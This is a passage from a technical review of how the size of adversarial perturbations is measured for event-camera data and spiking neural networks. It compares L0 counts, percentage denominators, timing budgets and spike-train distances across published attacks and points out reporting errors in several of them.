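The count also ignores when an event occurs. SpikeFool added most of its events near the start of the recording. Büchel and colleagues attribute this to their non-leaky units, which keep the effect of an early pulse until later pulses arrive.

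One remedy is to count the two kinds of flip separately. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Klicpera and Günnemann, 2020) allows at most r_a additions (changes from 0 to 1) and at most r_d deletions (changes from 1 to 0). An ordinary L0 limit of r covers every combination with r_a + r_d = r. A limit of three flips, for example, covers three additions, three deletions, or a mix of the two that totals three.

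Bojchevski and colleagues use these two budgets for certificates, which guarantee that no perturbation within the budgets changes a model's answer. Their method, randomized smoothing, runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input and takes the majority answer. Flipping every entry with the same probability would ruin sparse data. In their example, a graph with 2,810 nodes and about six links per node, a flip probability of 1 percent would add about 28 random links per node. On the 138,720-cell N-MNIST grid, it would add roughly 1,345 events to an average recording and delete at most 42. Their method therefore uses different flip probabilities for zeros and ones. *Hierarchical Randomized Smoothing* (2023) adopts the same two budgets.

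Separate budgets for additions and deletions let researchers match the limits to what an attacker can do. But they don't determine how many additions are as serious as one deletion, and they count all additions equally, regardless of where they occur.

### Clusters, scattered changes and patches

SpikeFool often inserts small clusters of events in key areas. Büchel and colleagues believe it does this because the network is robust to scattered noise. A person watching the recording would probably take scattered events for ordinary sensor noise but might notice a cluster. On a black-and-white page, scattered dots are easier to notice than flipped pixels attached to a stroke. A correction for spacing that suits one kind of data could therefore make the measure worse for the other.

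Yao, Zhao and Gu (2024), in *Exploring Vulnerabilities in Spiking Neural Networks*, provide figures on how much the choice of entries matters. Their attack works directly on the list of events. It can delete existing events, reverse their polarity, or add events at a selected set of extra positions in space and time. Yao and colleagues compared several ways of selecting these positions for targeted attacks on DVS Gesture:

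| Source of the extra positions | Attack success rate | Events added or removed |
|---|---|---|
| A recording of the target gesture | 87% | 19% |
| Events from other classes | 22–32% | 16–31% |
| Random positions | 20–24% | 12–13% |

The ranges cover three random selections. The attack was about three times as successful with positions from the target gesture as with positions from other classes, although it added or removed a similar share of events.

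Universal patches, which add many events but require no knowledge of the recording, are an extreme case. Büchel and colleagues computed one patch for each target gesture and placed it at a random position within the area of the original movement. In simulation, the network classified the patched recordings as the target gesture 50 to 99 percent of the time, depending on the target.

They compared these with random patches of the same size, in which every pixel had a 50 percent chance of emitting an event at each time step. If the steps were 0.5 milliseconds long, as for the computed patches, a random patch of 10 × 10 pixels would add about 20,000 events over 200 milliseconds. Random patches worked 81 and 77 percent of the time when the targets were the two waving gestures, but never for four other targets. The position of a patch also affected the result. When the researchers moved a computed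 patch far from the gesture, the network usually output whichever gesture it associated with the new position.

These patches have much higher L0 counts than SpikeFool's perturbations, but one patch works on many recordings. No count of changed entries measures this, so papers have to report it separately.

### Weighting the flips

Researchers in document imaging looked for alternatives to counting changed pixels before anyone attacked neural networks by flipping them. Cheng and Kot (2004), in *Objective distortion measure for binary images*, note that for binary images, standard signal-to-noise measures depend only on the number of changed pixels and do not match human perception. Lu, Kot and Shi (2004), in *Distance-reciprocal distortion measure for binary document images*, propose a measure that compares each flipped pixel with its neighbours and gives closer neighbours more weight. They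 report that it matches human judgements well.

A simplified version that uses only the eight nearest pixels shows how this works. The weight is 1 divided by the distance, so the four pixels directly beside the flipped one have a weight of 1 and the four diagonal ones about 0.71. The score for a flip is the total weight of the neighbours whose original colour differs from the flipped pixel's new colour:

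- A new black dot on a white area differs from all eight neighbours and scores 6.83.
- A black pixel added to the straight edge of a stroke touches three black pixels and scores 4.41.
- Filling a one-pixel hole inside a stroke scores 0.

Seven isolated dots then score 47.8 and ten separate edge pixels score 44.1, so the perturbation with more flips counts as smaller. The comparison between SCAR and Vanilla-SCAR shows the need for this kind of correction.

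However, this score is not a metric. Filling a hole scores 0 even though the image has changed. The score is also asymmetric, because adding an isolated dot scores 6.83 but deleting it scores 0. An attacker could remove a one-pixel decimal point from an amount of money without increasing the score.

Cheng and Kot's own measure combines changes in smoothness with changes in connectivity (which parts of the image are joined together). It could detect a flip that closes the gap in a "c" and turns it into an "o". Distance weighting might give that flip a low score because most of the surrounding pixels are already black. But neither kind of weighting measures whether the correct label has changed. Both apply to still images, and using them on event data would require deciding how a distance in time compares with a distance in space.

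### Restricting which entries may change

SCAR's edge rule leaves the count as it is but limits where the attacker can flip pixels. This rules out most isolated dots, but it does not limit how far a stroke can grow. SCAR recomputes the edge after every flip, so the next pixel can attach to the one just added. Seven flips could extend a stroke by seven pixels, a quarter of the width of an MNIST image. The rule would even permit the extra stroke that turned a 7 into a 9.

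Yao and colleagues restrict their attack to the positions of events in the original recording and in a recording from the target class. This makes the search much smaller and ensures that the altered recording has no more events than the two recordings together. But the attack could still replace all the original events with those of the other recording, and the model would then be right to assign the result to the target class. An attack restricted in this way therefore still needs a limit on the number of changes.

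### Penalising changes

Yao and colleagues also add a penalty for changes to the quantity that their attack minimises:

ℓ(F(E₀ + ΔE), y) + λ · ‖ΔE\*‖₁

The first term is small when the model gives the target label y for the altered recording. In the second term, ΔE\* is the change to a full grid that contains 1 for a "brighter" event, −1 for a "darker" one and 0 for no event. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding or deleting an event increases the penalty by λ, and reversing an event's polarity increases it by 2λ, although a reversal changes only one entry.

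They also describe upper and lower limits on the total number of events in the altered recording. These limits can't replace a count of changes, because an attacker who adds 1,000 events and deletes 1,000 others leaves the total unchanged.

The penalty did not work as intended. When Yao and colleagues raised λ from 0 to as much as 100, the attack became less successful in most of their tests, but the number of events added or removed hardly changed. They attribute this to the random sampling in their search.

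The perturbations were also large, changing almost as many entries as the recordings originally had events. An average N-MNIST recording had about 3,900 events before the attack and 5,300 afterwards, and about 3,800 entries differed between the two versions. If the attack reversed no polarities, it added about 2,600 events and deleted 1,200. Yao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attack neither removed nor added events to a significant extent.

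Even a penalty that worked would not measure size, because the effect of λ depends on the scale of the first term. The same value may permit many changes on one model and few on another. Readers still need to know how many entries the finished perturbation changes, and an average is a poor substitute. For N-MNIST, Yao and colleagues report a mean squared error of about 0.77, which their formula defines as an average over the full grid. That grid has about 4.6 million entries, so 3,800 changes could produce an average of at most 0.003, and they must have divided by a much smaller number.

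## Percentages: what the count is divided by

A count of changed entries doesn't reflect the size of the input, so many papers report it as a percentage. Some divide the count by the number of cells in the grid, others by the number of events in the recording or black pixels in a character.

Suppose an attack flips k cells in a grid of N cells, n of which hold an event. The flips amount to k/N of the cells and k/n of the events, and

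k/N = (k/n) · (n/N)

where n/N is the occupied share of the grid. In sparse data this share is small, so dividing by cells gives a much smaller percentage than dividing by events.

### Empty cells make a change look tiny

The retiming attack by Yu and colleagues can move up to 400 events at its largest N-MNIST budget for binary grids. That is 14.2 percent of the events, but dividing 400 by the grid's 23,120 cells gives only 1.7 percent. Each move empties one cell and fills another, so up to 800 cells, or 3.5 percent, can change.

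"The number of events" can mean the number of occupied cells or the number of events in the original list. For an average recording, 400 is 14.2 percent of the occupied cells but only 9.6 percent of the 4,172 events in the original list.

The share of cells also depends on how finely the researcher divides time. Suppose an attacker adds 200 events to an average N-MNIST recording, each in an empty cell of its own:

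| Time bins | Cells in the grid | Share of cells changed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 23,120 | 0.87% |
| 60 | 138,720 | 0.14% |
| 300 | 693,600 | 0.029% |

The attacker adds the same 200 events each time, which is 4.8 percent of the original list. Narrower bins make the reported percentage 30 times smaller even though the attack has not improved.

With wide bins, the percentage of events and the percentage of grid cells can be fairly close. Yu and colleagues divide each DVS Gesture recording into ten bins, and 4,000 retimed events are 2.45 percent of all events. This implies about 163,000 events on a grid of 327,680 cells, so about half the cells are occupied, and 4,000 is 1.2 percent of all cells.

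With narrow bins, the percentage of cells changed and the percentage increase in events can differ by a factor of several hundred. For tests on a neuromorphic chip, Büchel and colleagues divided 200-millisecond slices of the gesture recordings into 100 bins, which gives 3,276,800 cells per slice. The successful attacks changed the number of events by a median of 903, which is less than 0.03 percent of the cells, but the median increase in the number of events was 9.3 percent.

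Lun and colleagues stress that their attack often succeeds on CIFAR10-DVS with fewer than 800 flips, "only 0.24%" of the input pixels. As a share of the event total that Yu's group implies for the same dataset and number of bins, 800 flips are about 0.8 percent, which is still small. But Lun's group uses the same limit on N-MNIST, where 800 flips amount to 3.5 percent of all cells and are equivalent to more than a quarter of the occupied cells.

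### Budgets set as a share of the grid

A percentage can also serve as a budget, in which case the denominator determines how many changes the attacker may make. In *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Spiking Neural Networks*, Bagheri, Simeone and Rajendran (2018) allow at most ε·N_X·T flips, where N_X is the number of input units and T is the number of time steps. Their inputs are handwritten digits of 16 × 16 pixels, with one input unit per pixel.

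In one of the two encodings, each pixel emits exactly one spike, and brighter pixels emit theirs earlier. A digit therefore has 256 spikes regardless of the number of time steps. With eight steps, the grid has 2,048 cells, and a budget of ε = 5/2048 allows five flips, equal to 0.24 percent of the cells or 2 percent of the spike count. That budget was enough to cut a normally trained network's accuracy to 34.2 percent at telling two digits apart, where guessing would give 50 percent. With 16 steps, the same ε would allow ten flips, although the digit would still have 256 spikes.

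In *Input-Specific and Universal Adversarial Attack Generation for Spiking Neural Networks*, Raptis and Stratigopoulos mistakenly describe this budget as a fraction of the number of input spikes. But 0.24 percent of 256 spikes is less than one spike, which would permit no attack.

Liang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Robust Spiking Neural Network Against Adversarial Perturbation*, also set their budget as a fraction of all cells. They calculate certified bounds on how far a network's output could move if some of the input were uncertain, and train the network to keep the same answer anywhere within those bounds. For event data, they pick a fraction ε of the cells at random and let each be 0 or 1.

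This choice makes sense because the same ε can describe both a range of pixel intensities in a photograph and a share of uncertain cells in a recording. With Poisson coding of photographs, if a pixel's intensity may lie anywhere in a band of width ε, each sampled cell has a probability ε of being uncertain.

The fraction still doesn't show how many cells are involved. Liang's group used ε = 0.005 on N-MNIST, which is about 115 cells on the full ten-step grid. But they ran the certified training on three steps to save time, which reduces the same ε to about 35 cells. They also acknowledge that the bounds hold only for the cells they picked. An attacker can choose the most damaging cells, so the result does not guarantee that a network resists every set of flips of that size.

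### Budgets set by the content

Some researchers instead base the budget on the number of events in the input. *Stealth Is a Relation, Not a Property* (Dipu, Miah and colleagues, 2026) limits its retiming attack to moving at most a fraction b of the original events, and its main results use 10 percent. In an average N-MNIST recording, that would be 417 events. The limit does not depend on the number of empty cells, but it increases with sensor noise. At 10 percent, the attacker can move 100 more events in a recording with 1,000 spurious events than in a clean recording of the same scene.

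Dividing by the original number of events also breaks two rules for a metric, symmetry and the triangle inequality. Adding 500 events to a recording of 1,000 is a 50 percent change, but deleting the same 500 from the result is a 33 percent change. If an attacker adds 900 events to a recording of 100 and then another 500, the two steps measure 900 and 50 percent, which sum to 950 percent, but the total change is 1,400 percent. Dividing by the number of cells in the grid avoids both problems because the grid stays the same size.

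For black-and-white text, Balkanski and colleagues wanted one rule for images of very different sizes, from single digits to handwritten numbers with about 50,000 pixels. They set the maximum number of flips to

k = α · (foreground pixels) / (characters)

with α = 1/5. A digit drawn with 100 foreground pixels gets a budget of 20 flips. A six-character licence plate with 1,200 gets 40, a fifth of an average character.

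Adding a white margin leaves this budget unchanged, whereas a budget based on all pixels would increase. Enlarging the image increases the budget by the same factor as the number of changed pixels in an alteration that looks the same. Dividing by the number of characters also makes sense, because changing one character is enough to alter a number or a word. But the rule gives thin writing a smaller budget than thick writing, and the attacker may use the whole budget on one thin character.

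### A sixfold lead on N-MNIST

Raptis and Stratigopoulos describe perturbation size as the percentage of input spikes that the attack flips, but their formula divides by the number of cells in the grid, which they label "input spikes size" in their tables. An average perturbation of 0.0305 percent on N-MNIST is therefore about 212 flips, or 5 percent of the number of events (about 4,172). A reader who relied on the written description would think it meant one or two flips.

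They compare this result with SpikeFool, the attack by Büchel and colleagues, and list SpikeFool's perturbation as 0.1845 percent. This looks like a sixfold lead, but the percentages refer to different grids. Raptis and Stratigopoulos used 300 time bins and Büchel's group used 60. The following recalculation is in neither paper, but it needs only their published figures:

- Raptis and Stratigopoulos: 0.0305% of 693,600 cells = 212 flips
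- SpikeFool: 0.1845% of 138,720 cells = 256 flips

The second result matches the median that Büchel and colleagues report. SpikeFool therefore needs about 1.2 times as many flips, and the rest of the sixfold difference comes from grid size.

Even the figure of 1.2 comes from comparing an average with a median. At a slightly different setting, SpikeFool's average additions and removals add up to about 222 flips, only 5 percent more than 212. This average is a little puzzling, because the median at the same setting is about 270, and a few very large perturbations should pull the average above the median. The average may include recordings that the network misclassified from the start, which needed no changes.

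The effect of the grid is even clearer in the attack by Lun and colleagues, which changed an average of 207 cells in a grid with ten bins, or 0.90 percent of the cells. Its perturbations are 29 times as large as those of Raptis and Stratigopoulos when measured as a share of cells, but slightly smaller when measured by the number of cells changed.

Raptis and Stratigopoulos mention that the grids differ, but argue that this counts in their favour because a larger grid is harder to search. Büchel and colleagues provide some evidence for this, since they found attacks harder at the finer time resolution they used on the chip. The median there was 903 events, compared with 200 flips for a similar setting on a grid with a fifth as many cells, so the share of cells hardly changed. However, the two tests used different networks, and the chip figure covers only attacks that worked on the chip. The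 N-MNIST results are evidence against the argument, since attacks on grids with 10, 60 and 300 bins all needed roughly 200 to 260 flips. Dividing by the number of cells assumes that a grid five times as large justifies five times as many flips, which nobody has shown.

### Small percentages can be large perturbations

The percentages are misleading even within one paper. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also attacked DVS Gesture and a set of spoken digits called SHD, which consists of spikes from a model of the inner ear. Their averages convert as follows:

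| Dataset | Cells | Share of cells flipped | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 693,600 | 0.0305% | 212 |
| SHD | 700,000 | 0.0585% | 410 |
| DVS Gesture | 47,513,600 | 0.0018% | 855 |

DVS Gesture has by far the smallest percentage and the most flips. The researchers call all three attacks extremely stealthy because no average is above 0.0585 percent, but that figure is weak evidence of low visibility when nearly all the cells are empty.

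They also built universal perturbations, each a fixed pattern of spikes that the attacker can add to any recording. The N-MNIST pattern fills 0.45 percent of the 693,600 cells. That is about 3,100 events, three quarters as many as an average recording contains, so a device that only counted events could probably detect the attack. They describe the patterns as imperceptible once added, but nobody tested whether people notice them.

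### On DVS Gesture the order reverses

The comparison on DVS Gesture also misstates the size of SpikeFool's grid. Raptis and Stratigopoulos list it as having 145 time steps, or 4,751,360 cells, but Büchel and colleagues cut the recordings into 200-millisecond slices and divided each slice into 20 frames, which gives 655,360 cells. Both versions have 10-millisecond bins, so Raptis and Stratigopoulos probably took the bin width from the SpikeFool paper and applied it to their own 1.45-second recordings.

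SpikeFool's median was between 116 and 311 flips, depending on its settings. Dividing by the correct number of cells makes its percentages about seven times as large as the published ones:

| Measure | Raptis and Stratigopoulos | SpikeFool |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cells, as published | 0.0018% | 0.0024–0.0065% |
| Share of cells, recalculated | 0.0018% | 0.018–0.047% |
| Flips per recording or slice | 855 | 116–311 |
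| Flips per second | 590 | 580–1,555 |

The mistake made SpikeFool look better by this measure than it should have. With the correct grid, Raptis and Stratigopoulos's attack leads by a factor of 10 to 26 in share of cells, but SpikeFool leads by a factor of roughly 3 to 7 in count. Per second of recording, their attack falls near the lower end of SpikeFool's range and is ahead of the two SpikeFool settings with the highest success rates.

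The same mistake affects the table's figure for the older attack by Marchisio and colleagues. The table lists the perturbation as 4.78 percent of the cells, but the attack's 227,343 flips are 35 percent of the correct grid.

These figures don't establish which attack is better, because the two groups attacked different networks. On N-MNIST, the network's accuracy was 98 percent for Raptis and Stratigopoulos and 85 percent for Büchel's group, and a less accurate network may be easier to fool. Raptis and Stratigopoulos also included recordings they had used for training, which may be harder to attack.

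Because of rounding, a published value of 0.0018 percent could stand for anything from 831 to 879 flips, or 573 to 606 per second, so the difference between 590 and 580 is within the rounding error. The denominator is also uncertain. The printed formula leaves out the two polarities, which would halve the number of cells and therefore the number of flips. But the SpikeFool percentages in the same tables are consistent only with a count that includes both polarities, so the denominator is probably the full grid.

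Flips per second is a sensible measure only if an attacker needs proportionally more flips to fool a network on a longer recording. That is plausible if the network adds up evidence over the whole recording, but a few flips at a critical moment may be enough.

### Choosing a denominator

The raw count is the most useful figure for an attacker who has to insert or delete events one by one, because adding 200 events takes 200 insertions on any grid. The share of events is a better guide to whether anyone would notice, because 200 extra events stand out more among 4,000 than among 160,000 and raise the event rate by a larger proportion. Researchers should also give the number of flips per second for an attack on a continuous stream.

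The share of cells flipped is suited to comparing attacks with random noise. If noise flips each cell with a probability of 0.1 percent, the expected share is 0.1 percent on a grid of any size. An attack that succeeds with a much smaller share must depend on which cells it flips. The share ranks attacks on the same grid in the same order as the count, but it can reverse the order for attacks on grids of different sizes.

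Papers should therefore report the numbers of flips, events and cells, along with the length of the recording, and state whether the number of events refers to the original list or to occupied cells. Averaging the percentages for each recording can also give a different result from dividing all the flips by all the events. If an attack flips 100 cells in a recording with 1,000 events and 100 in one with 10,000, the average share of events is 5.5 percent, but the flips add up to only 1.8 percent of all the events. A reader couldn't work out the number of flips from the 5.5 percent and the total number of events.

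Raptis and Stratigopoulos published their grid sizes, so readers can calculate that 0.0305 percent corresponds to 212 flips. They did not list the number of events in their 1.45-second gesture recordings, so readers need the recordings themselves to calculate what share of the events 855 flips represent.

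## Timing budgets: measuring how far events are moved

A retiming attack changes the timestamps of events but not their pixels or polarities. The number of events at each pixel therefore stays the same, and so does the image produced by summing the recording over time. A monitor that compares event totals or average event rates would detect no difference.

A count of changed cells goes up when an event is moved in time, but it doesn't reflect how far the event moved. Moving an event from the third time bin to the fourth changes two cells, and so does moving it from the third to the tenth. Measuring how far events move requires a distance in time.

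### Shifts as a share of the recording

In *Adversarial Attack for Asynchronous Event-based Data*, Lee and Myung (2022) moved events in time and added new ones to attack object recognition networks on N-Caltech101. They describe this as the first adversarial attack on event data itself. The networks take grids as input, and the grid cells hold values calculated from event times, so moving an event can change the input even if the event stays in the same bin.

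One study scales each recording to a length of 1 and lets every event move by at most ε/(B·f), where B is the number of bins and f is the relative frequency of the camera's repeated movements. In the main tests, this limit was one bin, which is a tenth of the recording for the ten-bin network and a fifth for the five-bin network. Retiming alone succeeded on about 96 percent of inputs with either network, while adding events alone succeeded on 15 and 25 percent, respectively.

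Lee and Myung tie the limit to the bin width because a long shift may put an event at the same position within another bin, where it could carry much the same information. With ten bins, the attack's success rate fell from 95.5 percent at a limit of 0.10 to 90.7 percent at 0.25. The larger limit permits every shift that the smaller one does, so the best possible attack under it is at least as strong. The drop must therefore come from the search, which took only three steps, each half as long as the limit.

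The effect of a shift also depends on bin width. Recordings altered to fool the ten-bin network fooled a one-bin network 0.7 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent in the opposite direction. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the wide bin merging the narrow ones, which cancels the small shifts between them.

### Three budgets for the same shifts

Yu and colleagues allow retiming only, and measure it in whole bins. Call each combination of pixel and polarity a line, j. For every occupied cell in bin s on line j, the attacker chooses an integer shift δₛ,ⱼ, which moves the event to bin s + δₛ,ⱼ on the same line. The new bin must lie within the recording. The size of the perturbation is then

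‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ |δₛ,ⱼ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

with the sum running over the occupied cells. This is the usual formula for the Lp norm, but the researchers apply it to the shifts instead of the changes in the grid's values. They use three versions as budgets:

- B∞, the largest shift: no event may move more than ε bins.
- B₁, the total shift: the distances that all events move may add up to at most ε bins.
- B₀, the number of events moved: at most ε events may have a non-zero shift.

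Unlike changes to a binary grid, shifts can have any whole-number size up to nine in a recording with ten bins, so the three budgets measure different things. Consider three perturbations of the same recording:

| Perturbation | Largest shift | Total shift | Events moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 events move 1 bin each | **1** | 12 | 12 |
| 3 events move 2 bins each | 2 | **6** | 3 |
| 1 event moves 8 bins | 8 | 8 | **1** |

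Which perturbation counts as smallest depends on the budget. A limit on the largest shift suits an attacker who can disturb every event slightly, while a limit on the number of events moved suits one who can reach only a few events but can delay them by any amount. A limit on the total shift allows trade-offs between how many events move and how far, so moving eight events by one bin each uses as much of the budget as moving one event by eight bins.

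An attack can also stay within all three limits. In one test on N-MNIST, Yu and colleagues allowed at most 300 moves, a total shift of 750 bins and a shift of three bins for any one event. The attack still succeeded on 92 to 96 percent of inputs for the three spiking networks, on both binary and integer grids.

### One event per cell

The definition also allows at most one event in each cell. Without this rule, two events could land in the same cell of a binary grid. The cell would still hold 1, so one event would be lost.

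The search enforces the rule by moving an event only into a cell that was empty from the start or whose original event has already been moved. This stops two events on the same line from swapping places, which would use two moves without changing the grid.

Different sets of moves can still produce the same binary grid. Suppose a pixel has events in bins 2 and 3 and none in bin 4. The attacker moves the event in bin 3 to bin 4, and then the one in bin 2 to bin 3. Moving the event in bin 2 straight to bin 4 would give the same grid. The two short moves have a largest shift of 1 and move two events, while the single long move has a largest shift of 2 and moves one. Someone who has only the original and altered grids therefore cannot tell how much of the budget the attacker used, although they can count the changed cells exactly.

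One move changes at most two cells, so moving k events gives the grid an L0 count of at most 2k. The count can be lower, as with the two short moves above, which together change only two cells. Retiming always fills as many cells of a binary grid as it empties, so the smallest number of moves that could have produced an altered grid is half the number of changed cells. Yu and colleagues nevertheless equate one move with one changed cell when they compare their attack with attacks that add or delete events.

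### A moved cell can contain several events

For integer grids, the paper's main text describes splitting each count into single events that obey the one-per-cell rule. The algorithm in the appendix instead moves all the events in a cell at once and counts this as one unit of the budget, whether the cell holds one event or ten.

The researchers' checks fit the second version, because they confirmed in every experiment that each line contained the same set of cell values before and after the attack. If a cell holds three events, the check passes when all three move together to an empty cell, but fails when only one of them moves.

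B₀ therefore limits the number of occupied cells that move, which can be smaller than the number of events that move. An average N-MNIST recording has about 1.5 events per occupied cell, so 400 randomly chosen moves would shift about 590 events. The total shift also doesn't count each event separately, so moving ten events from one cell to the next adds only 1 to it.

A 1 in a binary grid may stand for several events that fell into the same bin. To produce a recording that matches the altered grid, the attacker would have to move all of them, because any event left behind would keep the original cell occupied.

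### Success rates under the three budgets

Yu and colleagues tested three spiking networks on each of three datasets, with ten bins per recording and an attacker who knows the network. The attack gives each event a probability for every possible shift and adjusts these probabilities to raise the network's error. At every step it runs the network on a valid retimed recording. On binary grids, the success rates for the three networks were:

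| Dataset | Largest shift of 1 bin | Total shift | Events moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | 99–100% | 26–69% at 500 bins; 95–100% at 1,000 | 13–79% at 200; 98.5–100% at 400 |
| DVS Gesture | 92–99% | 53–64% at 2,000 bins; 98–100% at 8,000 | 28–56% at 1,000; 98.5–99% at 4,000 |
| CIFAR10-DVS | 100% | 47–84% at 2,000 bins; 97–100% at 8,000 | 25–52% at 1,000; 73–100% at 4,000 |

A one-bin shift is the smallest possible B∞ budget, but it can change the data a lot because it applies to every event. On DVS Gesture, it lets the attacker move about 163,000 occupied cells, compared with 4,000 under the largest B₀ budget in the table. The attack already succeeds almost every time on most of the networks with this budget, so the results do little to show which network is more robust. The other two budgets can be increased in small steps and distinguish the networks much better. With 200 moves on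 N-MNIST, for example, the attack fooled one network 13 percent of the time and another 79 percent.

On DVS Gesture, all three networks were slightly more vulnerable to a total shift of 8,000 bins than to one-bin shifts of any number of events (B∞ = 1). Under the total budget, most events moved by one bin, but some moved by two, which is not allowed under B∞ = 1. The search also ran for 40 steps under the total budget and only 20 under B∞, so the difference may partly reflect the extra steps.

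According to the paper's abstract, the attack succeeds over 90 percent of the time on DVS Gesture while moving fewer than 2 percent of the events. With 2,000 moves, or 1.2 percent of the events, the success rate passed 90 percent on one network (90.9 percent) but not on the other two (67.9 and 87.2 percent). The next budget tested, 4,000 moves, is 2.45 percent of the events, which is over the abstract's 2 percent limit.

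### Are integer grids more robust?

Yu and colleagues found integer grids "consistently more robust" than binary ones under the total and number budgets. With a total shift of 8,000 bins on DVS Gesture, the attack succeeded on 55 to 69 percent of inputs with integer grids and 98 to 100 percent with binary grids. On CIFAR10-DVS, switching from binary to integer grids lowered the success rate from about 97 to 66 percent for two networks, but the rate stayed at 100 percent for the third.

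Their explanation is that moving a single event on a binary grid switches a cell fully on or off, while event counts produce more varied values inside the network, which makes the same change relatively smaller. The budgets favour the attacker on integer grids, where one move can carry several events, so the way moves are counted is unlikely to explain the gap on DVS Gesture.

The evidence from N-MNIST is much weaker. Two of the three networks were about equally vulnerable with either grid. The third, VGGSNN, looked far more robust with integer grids, where 300 moves fooled it only 11.2 percent of the time. But when the researchers attacked six networks jointly with the same budget, VGGSNN failed on 97.6 percent of inputs. The joint attack on binary grids fooled it 86.3 percent of the time. VGGSNN had therefore looked robust only because the first search missed attacks that worked, and the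 integer grid offers no clear protection on this dataset. The researchers report no joint attack on the other two datasets, so the gaps between grids there could shrink as well.

The success rate also depends on how the search handles the budget. For VGGSNN on integer DVS Gesture recordings, removing the term that steers the search towards the total budget lowered the success rate from 79.1 to 42.4 percent, although the final perturbations obeyed the same limit in both cases. A low success rate at a given timing budget can therefore result from an ineffective search.

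### How long is one bin?

If a recording is split into ten bins of equal duration, each bin is a tenth of its length. A one-bin shift is therefore about 30 milliseconds in N-MNIST, where recordings last 300 milliseconds. In *Neuromorphic Datasets Processing*, by fangwei123456, the timestamps of a DVS Gesture example span about 5.04 million units. These must be microseconds, since the gestures last about six seconds on average. One bin in this example is then about half a second, so a B∞ budget of 3, the largest that Yu and colleagues tested, would let every event move by up to 1.5 seconds.

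Even long shifts leave an N-MNIST digit recognizable in the image summed over time, but they might change the correct label of a DVS Gesture recording. Yu and colleagues observe that the main strokes of the hands and arms stay largely intact in their example images. However, they did not ask people to classify the altered gestures, and none of the images has a B∞ budget of 2 or 3.

These durations assume that the bins are equally long. Yu and colleagues write only that they bin events "over fixed windows", which suggests equal durations but could also mean equal numbers of events. Both methods are common enough that SpikingJelly, a software library for spiking networks, supports both, as the options "time" and "number". The tutorial by fangwei123456 divides gesture recordings by number.

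If bins hold equal numbers of events, they are short during fast movement and long during pauses. The same one-bin shift could then be a tenth of a second for one event and a full second for another. Retiming events would also move the bin boundaries. If each bin holds 100 events and the attacker moves five from bin 3 to bin 4, anyone who divides the altered recording by number again will put the first five events of the new bin 4 into bin 3. The network will then receive a different grid from the one the attacker tested.

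Even when bins have equal durations, the number of bins an event moves is a poor measure of how far it moves in time. An event in the last microsecond of a bin needs to move only a microsecond to reach the next one, while an event at the start has to cross the whole bin. If events are spread evenly, the average distance to the next boundary is half a bin, or about 15 milliseconds on N-MNIST.

Changing the number of bins changes the budget as well. For VGGSNN on binary DVS Gesture recordings, Yu and colleagues kept the nominal budgets fixed and used narrower bins:

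| Time bins | Success at a total shift of 8,000 bins | Success at 4,000 events moved |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| 20 | 90.6% | 48.0% |
| 30 | 49.2% | 23.0% |
| 40 | 29.1% | 13.3% |

With 40 bins, each bin is a quarter as long, so the same total of 8,000 bins allows a quarter as much movement in seconds. The attacker would need 32,000 bins to move events as far in total as before. The limit of 4,000 moves isn't measured in time, but it covers a smaller share of the grid because narrower bins spread the events over more cells. The researchers attribute the fall under both budgets to this increase in occupied cells. The table therefore doesn't show that narrow bins protect a network against an attacker who can delay events by a fixed number of milliseconds.

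### Comparison with sensor jitter

Yu and colleagues justify timing budgets partly by pointing to timestamp noise, or jitter, in real cameras. They write that their attack "stays within the range of sensor timing uncertainty", but they do not convert any budget into milliseconds or give a figure for the jitter.

The camera specifications suggest that the claim is wrong for shifts of a whole bin. Event cameras typically record time in steps of one microsecond. Lichtsteiner and colleagues' 2008 paper, which Yu and colleagues cite, describes a camera with 128 × 128 pixels, the resolution of DVS Gesture, and a latency of 15 microseconds. A 30-millisecond bin is 2,000 times as long as that latency, and a half-second bin is more than 30,000 times as long. Also, only variation in the latency, called jitter, could resemble an attack, because delaying all events equally does not change the intervals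 between them.

Small timing errors can still move an event to another bin if it is close to a boundary. If events are spread evenly over ten bins, which have nine boundaries between them, errors of up to 15 microseconds in either direction could move about 0.09 percent of N-MNIST events across a boundary, or roughly four per recording. Errors of up to a millisecond could move about 6 percent, or 250 events. That is similar to the 200 to 400 moves in the B₀ budgets, although the events moved by noise would not be chosen for the damage they do. On the five-second gesture recording, millisecond errors could move less than 0.4 percent of events to another bin, while a B∞ budget of 1 allows every event to change bins.

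The shifts also differ from random noise in their direction. On binary DVS Gesture recordings, the attack tended to delay "brighter" events and advance "darker" ones. Independent timing errors would not depend on polarity, so comparing the two polarities might reveal the attack even if each shift were small. Yu and colleagues report no test with random shifts of the same size, which would show how much of the damage comes from the amount of movement rather than the choice of events.

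Their attempts to train resistant networks also suggest that a one-bin shift is a large disturbance. On binary grids, VGGSNN classified 95 percent of unaltered gestures correctly after normal training, but only 23 percent after training against attacks that shifted events by at most one bin. Part of this loss may come from the difficulty of training against a strong attack, since the same network kept 52 percent accuracy on integer grids. But networks trained on real recordings already cope with whatever jitter the camera produced.

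## Distances between spike trains and between sets of events

A limit on time shifts does not account for added events, and a count of changed cells is the same whether an event is delayed by one bin or seven. Comparing an attack that adds events with one that moves them requires a single scale for both. Neuroscientists developed such scales to compare spike trains, which are lists of the times at which a nerve cell fired. The events of one polarity at one pixel form the same kind of list.

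### The Victor–Purpura distance

Victor and Purpura, in *Metric-space analysis of spike trains*, define the distance between two spike trains as the lowest total cost of turning one into the other. Adding or deleting a spike costs 1, and moving one by a time Δt costs q·|Δt|, where q is the cost per unit of time. Deleting a spike and inserting it elsewhere costs 2, so a lowest-cost sequence of edits never moves a spike further than 2/q.

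If q is zero, moving a spike adds nothing to the distance, so the distance is the difference in the number of spikes and every retiming attack has size zero. If q is very large, deleting a spike and inserting a new one adds less than moving it, so the distance between trains of m and n spikes with c exact coincidences is m + n − 2c. This equals the L0 count on a grid fine enough to give every event its own cell.

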